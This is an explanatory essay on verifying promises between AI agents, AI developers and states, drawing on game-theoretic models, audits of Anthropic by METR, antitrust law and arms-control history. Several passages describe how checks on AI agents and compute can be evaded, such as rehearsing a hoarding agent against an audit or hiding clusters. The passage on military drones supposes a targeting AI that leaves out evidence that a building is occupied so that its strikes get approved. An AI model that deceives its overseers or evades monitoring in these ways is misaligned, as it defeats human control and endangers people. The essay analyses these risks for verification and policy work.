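False alarms raise the threshold. If the check wrongly flags an honest agent with probability *f*, that agent shows restraint while the other side hoards, so it gets *S* = 0. An honest agent then gets only 3(1 − *f*) on average, and the threshold becomes (2 + 3*f*)/4, which is 0.575 for *f* = 0.1. If the bicycle maker announces the result before midnight, a wrongly flagged agent can hoard as well and get 1 instead of 0, which lowers the threshold to 0.55.

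The best tool in AuditBench, which succeeds 58% of the time, would barely meet this standard, and only if the scooter maker couldn't test its agent against the audit beforehand. If the company privately tried five versions of its hoarder, the effective *d* would fall to about 0.07.

The threshold also rises with the gain from cheating. If the shortage is so severe that a lone hoarder gains 20 instead of 5, *d* must reach 17/19, or about 0.89. A check that is reliable enough for routine orders may therefore be inadequate for the deals where cheating is most profitable.

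### When an agent that passes is worth dealing with

The bicycle maker must decide whether to deal with an agent that has passed the check. Let *q* be the probability that the agent is genuine. Dealing gives the bicycle maker 3 if the agent is genuine and 0 if it isn't. If the bicycle maker refuses, both companies hoard and it gets 1. Dealing is therefore at least as good as refusing when 3*q* ≥ 1, so *q* must be at least 1/3. In general, the condition is *q* ≥ (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*).

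This condition is usually easy to meet, but a larger possible loss makes it harder. If the bicycle maker would have to close its factory after being the only one to show restraint, for a payoff of −10, then *q* must be at least 11/13, or about 85%.

A check can meet the bicycle maker's condition and still fail to deter cheating. Suppose 90% of companies send honest agents out of habit, and the check catches 30% of disguised hoarders and never rejects an honest agent. An agent that passes is then honest with probability 93%, so the bicycle maker will deal with it. But a disguised hoarder earns 3.8 on average, while an honest agent earns 3. As companies notice this, more of them will cheat, and once fewer than about 26% send honest agents, the bicycle maker does better to refuse everyone.

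### When checking is optional and costs money

These thresholds assume that the bicycle maker always checks, but it might skip the check to save money, and the scooter maker might count on that. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this problem with an example in which Alice considers letting an AI from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000 equally. Otherwise, Bobble takes all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer run the AI in a sandbox and learn exactly what it will do. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

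| | Bobble's AI is honest | Bobble's AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it without checking** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice checks, then decides** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice walks away if she has no option to check. If she has one, then in one equilibrium Bobble steals 7% of the time and Alice checks 5/6 of the time. If Bobble never stole, Alice would stop paying for checks, and Bobble would then gain by stealing. At 7%, the average loss a check prevents equals its price. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. In another equilibrium, Bobble usually steals and Alice walks away without checking, so the option to check doesn't guarantee a deal.

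Making the check cheaper changes how often Bobble steals but not how often Alice checks. At $3,500, Bobble steals only 3.5% of the time, while Alice still checks 5/6 of the time, the rate at which Bobble gains nothing by stealing. If a check costs more than $20,000, Alice does better to walk away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap checking makes a better outcome possible for both sides whenever distrust of the checked party is the only obstacle to cooperation.

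A second obstacle to the motor-controller deal is that each side must be able to check the other. In this model, the checker does whatever is best for itself once it knows the other side's action, so a bicycle maker that knew the scooter agent would show restraint would gain most by hoarding. The bicycle maker's agent therefore has to follow the conditional rule, and the scooter maker has to be able to check that it does.

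Checking can also make a party worse off, even the checker. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which the checker chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right. Each cell shows the checker's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without checks, the other player goes left, because left is better for it whatever the checker does. The checker responds with down and gets 2. If the other player knows the checker will look first, it can safely go right, because the checker's best response is then up. The checker gets only 1, even if looking is free and voluntary.

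In another example, easy simulation makes both players lose. Two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them keeps the profit in an account with a four-letter password, which the other could try to guess. Nobody would risk prison on a guess among 456,976 possibilities, so the business goes ahead. However, a partner who could easily simulate the account holder could learn the password in advance. The account holder would expect this and refuse to start the business.

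Kovařík and colleagues show that working out whether checking will help is computationally hard in general, although the effect of checks that use few resources is quick to work out for games in which all outcomes have different payoffs.

The model also assumes that a simulation predicts the agent's exact action, even if the agent chooses at random. If Alice can learn only the odds, Bobble could build an AI that steals just under 20% of the time. Alice would still gain slightly on average by trusting it, but less than the check costs. The follow-up study *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) found that this weaker kind of checking can still increase cooperation when the checker has more choices than full trust or none, such as entrusting only part of her savings. The weaker check doesn't help if the checked party sees the checker's move before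 making its own.

### Binding an agent and binding its principal

Even if the check on its agent is perfect, the scooter maker can still retrain the agent, overrule it or order parts by telephone. A company that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of discovery, so the bargain depends on the lowest *d* across all routes. Suppose attestation catches 99% of agent swaps, but the supplier reports only 30% of telephone orders. Cheating by telephone then earns 3.8 on average, and the bargain fails however good the check on the agent is.

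**Repeated attestation** helps only with changes to the agent and does not monitor telephone calls. In a long partnership, the bicycle maker can request new reports at unpredictable times. If it does so once an hour on average, it has a 39% chance of catching a change that lasts half an hour. Averaging two requests an hour raises the chance to 63%.

A **deposit** affects the principal directly, because the company loses it whichever route it used to cheat. If each company puts up an amount *D* that it forfeits when caught, the threshold falls to

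*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P* + *D*).

With *D* = 6, the threshold is 2/10, so a 30% chance of discovering a telephone order is enough. False alarms now cost more, because an honest company can lose its deposit too. With *f* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.29, so the 30% chance is barely enough. If the deposit exceeds 17, an honest company does better without the deal.

Someone has to hold the deposits and decide whether a breach occurred. A short program can do this if the evidence is simple, such as a signed order for more than 400 controllers. For harder cases, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests an arbitrator that several parties build together, so that none can secretly bias it. The arbitrator would have to be much more capable than the agents it judges, and the gains from the bargains would have to cover its running costs.

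A **legal contract** works like a deposit that nobody has to pay in advance. If the damages are 6 and a court awards them in half of the cases where the bicycle maker discovers cheating, the contract has the same effect as a deposit of 3, and the threshold is 2/7, or 0.29. Signed messages and attestation reports can make an award more likely. But a judgment may take years, the loser may be unable to pay, and courts don't enforce unlawful agreements. Two buyers that agree to limit their orders for the same part would need legal advice on whether their agreement is lawful.

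**Reputation** requires the companies to expect further deals. Suppose each company cooperates until the other hoards once, and then hoards forever. Let γ be the value of a payoff in the next deal relative to the same payoff now, including the chance that there is no next deal. Cooperation is stable when

*R*/(1 − γ) ≥ *T* + γ*P*/(1 − γ), which means γ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

This is the same fraction as before, so γ must be at least 1/2. The formula assumes that the victim always notices. If it notices with probability *d*, γ must be at least 1/(1 + *d*) with these payoffs. For telephone orders that the victim notices 30% of the time, the minimum is 0.77.

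Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that cooperation based on reputation can be brittle. They cite experiments in which players on a social network heard about one another's defections. As conditions gradually worsened, the group that could sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one. Reputation also gives no protection in a deal so large that the winner won't need another.

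Reputation can also work through a third party. If the bicycle maker can't judge the scooter maker's agent but both companies have a long history with the same supplier, the supplier can vouch for each to the other. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes networks of such links, though it calls the path from this idea to a practical system shaky.

### Three promises between AI developers

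AI developers face similar choices. Each might prefer to spend more time on safety if its rivals did too, but fears losing its lead if it slows down alone. Three promises they could make to one another differ greatly in how easily a rival can check them.

| Promise | What a rival has to check | Best available evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To run a given agent in a transaction | One program, for the length of the deal | Attestation or a cryptographic proof, tied to signed messages | Whether the company acts by other means |
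| To test each model before release | That adequate tests took place on the released weights | An outside auditor's report, tied to a hash of the weights | Whether the tests could have found the problem, and how the company used the model before release |
| To delay training | That no large training run is under way on any of the company's machines | Auditors with access to staff, schedules and computing records | Whether there are hidden or renamed runs, and whether the company would have started earlier |

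Rivals can partly check whether a developer has kept a promise to test, because releases are public and a missing report is easy to notice. The quality of the tests is harder to judge. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A rival that knew only that Anthropic had done an assessment would have overestimated how strong the assessment was.

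Promises that depend on a threshold can also cause disputes between honest parties. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If two developers had agreed to slow down at such a threshold, one could accuse the other of cheating when they had only read the evidence differently.

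### What a rival could check about Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

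Rivals could check little of this from outside. They couldn't see whether a large run was under way in November, and a release date months later would be poor evidence because many other things affect it. They also couldn't tell whether Anthropic had ever been ready to start in November. A company short of chips or behind schedule could announce the same delay without giving anything up. The 14-day wait applies to using a model inside the company, so only someone with access to its internal records could confirm it.

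Staff moves are easier to observe. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to other work, including alignment. Rivals recruit from the same small group of people and would probably hear if this hadn't happened. The move also takes staff away from capabilities work whether or not the delay is genuine, which makes it better evidence of the company's intentions than the announced date.

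The announcement is also somewhat more credible because Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important to its value. But they would first have to discover that the statement was false.

Anthropic asked for nothing in return for its six-week pretraining pause, so no rival had to decide whether to rely on it. If two developers each agreed to such a pause, the speed of detection would matter as well as its probability. If the second developer discovers after two weeks that the first has started training, it can start too, and the first gains two weeks. If it finds out only when the first releases its model, the first gains the full six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing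 that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Short steps can reduce the temptation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each waits for proof of the other's last step before taking its own. Two developers could similarly agree to wait two weeks at a time and renew the agreement only after auditors confirm that both kept it. Such a sequence doesn't always exist, because at some point one side may gain by stopping.

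### Auditors inside the company

Someone inside the company could check much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and described this as the key step for verifying promises to slow down. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

Anthropic began to do this in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

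A rival still depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A rival therefore gets a verdict without much of the evidence behind it, much as it would from an AI inspector that reports only whether an agent passed.

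An auditor's yes-or-no verdict may be enough to support an agreement to delay. Whether a pretraining run above a given size has begun is a much narrower question than how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, and the answer reveals no technical secrets. The rival has to trust the auditor's independence and its ability to find a hidden run.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks both the independence and the staff to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

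The objection about authority is less serious for a bargain than for regulation. An auditor that confirms a delay doesn't need the power to stop a training run. If Anthropic revoked the auditor's access, rivals could treat that as a breach, provided the auditor was free to announce it. The lack of independence is harder to overcome, because a rival can't tell a biased verdict from an accurate one. Two developers could reduce this problem by each choosing one member of a joint team that inspects both. Some auditors already work with several developers. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

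### Antitrust law

A company may generally delay its own product for any reason, but an agreement between competitors to delay may violate US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Verification makes the legal problem worse in one respect. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels tend to fail when their members can't detect one another's secret price cuts. A cartel needs the same checks that would let developers trust a joint delay, so a regulator might see a shared inspection scheme as evidence of an unlawful agreement.

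Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law requiring every developer to slow down would make an agreement between competitors unnecessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it gives companies strong enough incentives by itself. Liability also compensates people whom an AI system has harmed, whereas a developer that kept its promise to wait would have lost only its lead.

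## Verification between states

Governments can openly agree on limits that antitrust law might bar competing companies from setting together, but no court can make a powerful state keep its promise. If one state breaks an agreement on AI, the other has to respond itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses including breaking the agreement in return, sanctions, export controls and, at the extreme, cyberattacks or military strikes. All of these also harm the state that uses them.

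States also have more reason to distrust hardware. The bicycle and scooter makers can both accept a chip's signed report of the software it has loaded, because neither expects the chip's manufacturer to take sides. American and Chinese inspectors could not assume that the makers of each other's chips were neutral. States' secrets are also more dangerous. The scooter maker's code might reveal its price limit, but inspecting a data centre that serves a country's armed forces might reveal how to attack that country.

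### Enough transparency, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why agreements to avoid an arms race are uncommon, even though a race is expensive for both sides and inspectors with enough access could detect almost any violation. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain by using what it learns against the other.

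In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Each attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. The agreement deters secret arming if

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here *S* is the two states' combined gain from the agreement, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for keeping it. *W* is the value of the future to the other state if it succeeds in arming, and *V* is that value if the agreement collapses. *k* is the cost of an attempt to arm, and δ is the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the advantage it can expect to gain.

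Suppose the two states dispute something worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so lasting peace is worth 10. A conflict would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the other with 3, so *S* = 2. Secret weapons would raise the other state's 3 to 8. If an attempt to build them costs 0.1, τ must be at least 43% when the chance of success is 25%, and at least 91% when it is 40%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

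But inspections can also make an attack more profitable. In this example, the agreement fails if they raise the inspecting state's conflict payoff from 5 to more than about 5.9. Peace would then be worth too little to keep the inspecting state from attacking and also keep the inspected state from expelling the inspectors and arming.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen.

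Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The bicycle maker would make the same mistake if it assumed that any agent with secret code is a hoarder.

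States can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty provided for a sensor at one missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Negotiators knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

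AI is harder to limit than battleships because the same equipment has civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma for states, which want to restrict the weapon but keep the valuable civilian technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats large AI data centres as harder to monitor than missile silos, which are easy to see and tell apart from other buildings, but easier than fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large chip clusters are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. But an inspector checking a cluster's workload could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, or which sites support its military.

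Daley warns that better AI makes this worse, because an inspecting state could store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with stronger models. The inspected state may therefore release less data, which leaves the inspecting state less certain and leads it to demand more access.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing the design

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. To confirm that a state is dismantling real warheads and not fakes, they have to examine objects whose design is secret. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), worries about leaks had kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

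*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of a method that compares objects without recording their shape. The method uses detectors that form bubbles when neutrons hit them. It needs at least one reference warhead that the inspectors believe is genuine, for instance because they picked it from a deployed missile.

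1. The two sides agree on a total number of bubbles for each detector, such as 1,200.
2. In private, the host works out how many bubbles a real warhead would leave in each detector, and preloads the rest. If a real warhead would leave 500, the host preloads 700.
3. The inspector randomly decides which set of preloaded detectors to use with the reference warhead and which to use with each inspected object.
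4. The inspector exposes the objects to a neutron beam and counts the bubbles.

A genuine warhead produces about 1,200 bubbles in every detector, the same as with no object present, so an inspector learns nothing about its design from the count. A fake that lets more neutrons through at one point might produce 1,300 there.

The host could prepare false preloads that match its fakes, but it doesn't know which set the inspector will use with which object. Suppose it presents nine fakes with nine false sets, plus the reference warhead with one honest set. With probability 1/10, the honest set goes to the reference warhead and the fraud succeeds. Otherwise, at least one object gets the wrong set. If a mismatch goes undetected 10% of the time, the fraud's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A second independent round reduces it to under 4%.

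The experiment used metal cubes instead of warheads. The system clearly detected a swapped pattern and an added or missing steel cube, but its result was less clear when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one.

The inspectors also have to trust the instrument. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that avoids digital chips because nobody can currently rule out hidden circuits among millions of tiny transistors. The device has about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. It counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows and blocks all other signals. It distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, but the researchers have not yet worked out how to certify the parts or check the rest of the equipment.

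Comparing two AI models is much easier than comparing two warheads, because inspectors can check whether the models' hashes match. But the hardware that runs a model has billions of transistors, so inspectors can't examine every part of it. And unlike a dismantled warhead, a deleted model may survive as a copy on another disk.

### Declared and undeclared computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out how states could check rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each state would declare its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. The other would then need to verify four claims:

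- The declared work really took place as described.
- The models, data and code in that work comply with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden clusters large enough for a violation.

As with the scooter maker's telephone orders, a state that cheats will choose the route least likely to be detected, which may be a hidden cluster.

The report describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims.

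| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code, models and data they use | States may distrust the manufacturer, and insecure chips may need replacing | Commercial versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides record data passing between chips | The most thorough versions need new hardware beside the chips | Needs development |
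| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether chips do more work than declared | Small violations can hide within the measurement error | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A few loyal people may keep a secret | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | People may lie successfully | Could start soon |
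| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | States already use it |

The technical layers would give more precise evidence, but according to the report, states will probably be able to evade them until researchers solve many remaining problems. Replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid that expense because engineers can add some versions to existing chips. Designers of taps and sensors can also put security ahead of speed.

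Inspectors use sensors to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The inspectors rerun samples of the declared work and use power readings to estimate the total work the chips did. If that estimate is off by 5%, the state could hide 360,000 chip-hours, enough to run 500 chips all month. Hiding that much would matter little under a rule about runs on 100,000 chips, but a great deal under a rule about small military models.

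Someone must analyse these records without passing secrets to the other side. The report suggests a shared computing facility. The inspecting state would supply and operate the machines, while the inspected state would control the surrounding building, block radio signals and search people as they leave. Only a small amount of agreed information, such as a verdict, would leave the facility.

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and frontier models have many potential whistleblowers because many people work on them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With ten people, it would be under 10%. A state could therefore reduce the risk of a report by restricting a secret project to a small, closely watched group, which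 becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

A programme could encourage reports by letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, meeting them regularly in person, and offering anonymity and rewards. Interviews might also catch people who had no intention of reporting. Both methods would help protect the technical layers, because tampering with chips or sensors also requires people.

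### Which mechanisms are ready

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace missing technology. For instance, inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, whereas chips that securely report their own location would have to be developed first. States could also limit the connections between groups of chips to prevent a large training run. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. They could still answer users' questions, but training a model across thousands of chips would be inefficient.

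*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud providers' billing records are usable now. Software that recognises AI training from a computer's activity has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Meters built into chips to count their calculations still need research. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters, but they were built to find faults and are not protected against tampering.

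Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most useful for treaties are the least mature. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. Chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get the meters into all the relevant chips. Ansari also argues that inspectors only need to be able to detect tampering, even if the hardware can't prevent it. This would help against a state that owns its data centres, because inspectors could treat a broken seal as a violation even if they never learned what the machine had done.

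Chinese and Western researchers have also worked on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and secure chips or network taps under infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and call for more research, testing and consultation with authorities and companies. They also consider how both countries could trust the research, which matters because neither is likely to install a monitoring device that only the other has examined.

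Most of these mechanisms would show which computation took place or which model the inspectors tested, which is enough to verify compliance with some rules. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs. Inspectors can check such a limit without knowing any model's objectives. Verifying a rule that a model must be safe depends on tests, which have the same limits between states as between companies.

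Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements, which is the closest they come to addressing the agent's objective. They thought this would probably be feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. The other state would also have to verify that the refusal was genuine and would last.

### A promise that a human will approve each strike

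Suppose two states promise that no military AI will order a strike without a human's approval, and each lets the other inspect its drones.

The software may run on one small computer inside the drone. The six layers mainly cover projects with thousands of chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Even if inspectors find the software and record its hash, its owner can later install a different version. A chip could report the current version before every flight, but few states would tell a rival that a mission was about to begin. The owner also has the physical access needed to forge the report.

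A simple device, such as a key switch that keeps the firing circuit open until someone turns it, could provide better evidence because inspectors can trace the wires without understanding the AI. But a remote operator has to approve a drone strike by radio, and a program can send the same signal. A valid digital signature shows that the sender had the right secret key, but the sender could still be a program. To find out who controls the secret key, inspectors would need access to the command post, which a state would be especially reluctant to grant.

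A state may also want a switch that removes the approval requirement in wartime, because an enemy could jam the radio link. Even if the state did not intend to use the switch in peacetime, the other side would have to plan for the possibility that it would.

Human approval can also mean very little. An operator with ten seconds to approve each of eighty targets satisfies the wording of the promise but hardly makes the decisions. The AI's objective matters as well, because an agent that tries to get its targets approved could leave out evidence that a building is occupied. Inspectors who checked only for a human signature would miss this, so they would have to test the targeting system, and the tests could reveal how to hide from it. As in the example of the two countries close to war, the inspected state would need proof that the other could not use what it learned in an attack.

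States can observe the people and procedures around a weapon more easily than its code. Crew numbers, training manuals and military exercises give some indication of whether humans make the decisions, and officers could report a change. This evidence is most useful for weapons with few sites and slow procedures, such as nuclear missiles. The United States and China reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends it as a basis for talks on other military uses. For thousands of drones, a state might get its best evidence only from the wreckage of a strike, which might not show who approved the strike.

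### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed measures that require little verification. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended that the two countries share information about new threats and how to test for dangerous capabilities. Each could then improve its own safety work without verifying the other's.

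*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that the dialogue had been established. He said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how the system would work.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would not require the two sides to trust each other first. Early in a crisis, agreed contacts and categories of incident could help them clarify what had happened. But a missing alert isn't evidence that nothing has happened. Earlier direct lines of communication have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

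Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The two phrases don't cover the same cases, because a single drone strike is a military decision but might not count as a major action.

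Reuters mentions other safeguards without describing them, and reports nothing about inspections, data exchanges or other ways to check compliance. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement could still be a starting point for negotiating which weapons it covers and what a human must do. For now, neither country has more reason to rely on the other's weapons than it had before the summit.

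### Whether partial verification is enough

Supporters of partial verification can point out that arms control has never depended on catching every violation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the chance of detection never has to reach 100%, because a state that benefits from an agreement has something to lose. Combining several imperfect checks can also raise the chance of detection. If three independent layers each have a 40% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 78%. The combined chance will be lower if one precaution by the violator, such as closer surveillance of staff, weakens several layers at once.

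Scher and Thiergart think states with strong political will and enough access could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they needed them very soon. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo makes a similar case from the history of nuclear agreements and reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

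States can also agree to less than a ban. Daley considers a rule requiring both sides to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and to allow monitoring of it. They could continue to develop AI but would be less likely to be surprised. Such a rule needs less trust than a ban because a state that learns of a large run can respond with one of its own.

The main objection is that a small undetected violation could be decisive. If the other state's payoff from secret arming were 9.5 instead of 8 in the example above, the required detection rate would rise from 43% to 68%. Daley says the leading state would have little incentive to join even a warning agreement if it expected its lead to bring a lasting advantage. Better algorithms could also produce a dangerous model from a training run below the limit, and a model can gain new abilities after training by using more computation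 on each answer.

Governments may disagree about how much risk to accept even when they have the same evidence. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither government based its number on seismology. Talks on the full ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Supporters conclude that states can still limit what they are able to check, but critics object that they leave out whatever they can't check, which with AI could include the most dangerous uses.

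Verification also can't make an unattractive agreement worth signing. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to encourage an agreement. A state that signs under such a threat may still look for ways to cheat, so it would need closer monitoring.

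Partial verification is much easier to justify for large training runs than for the behaviour of military agents. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for months, which gives the other side time to notice and respond. If the other side has a 30% chance of detecting the run each month, it has a 66% chance of detecting it within three months. A drone's owner can remove the need for human approval with one software update, and the other side may not learn of the change until the drone strikes.
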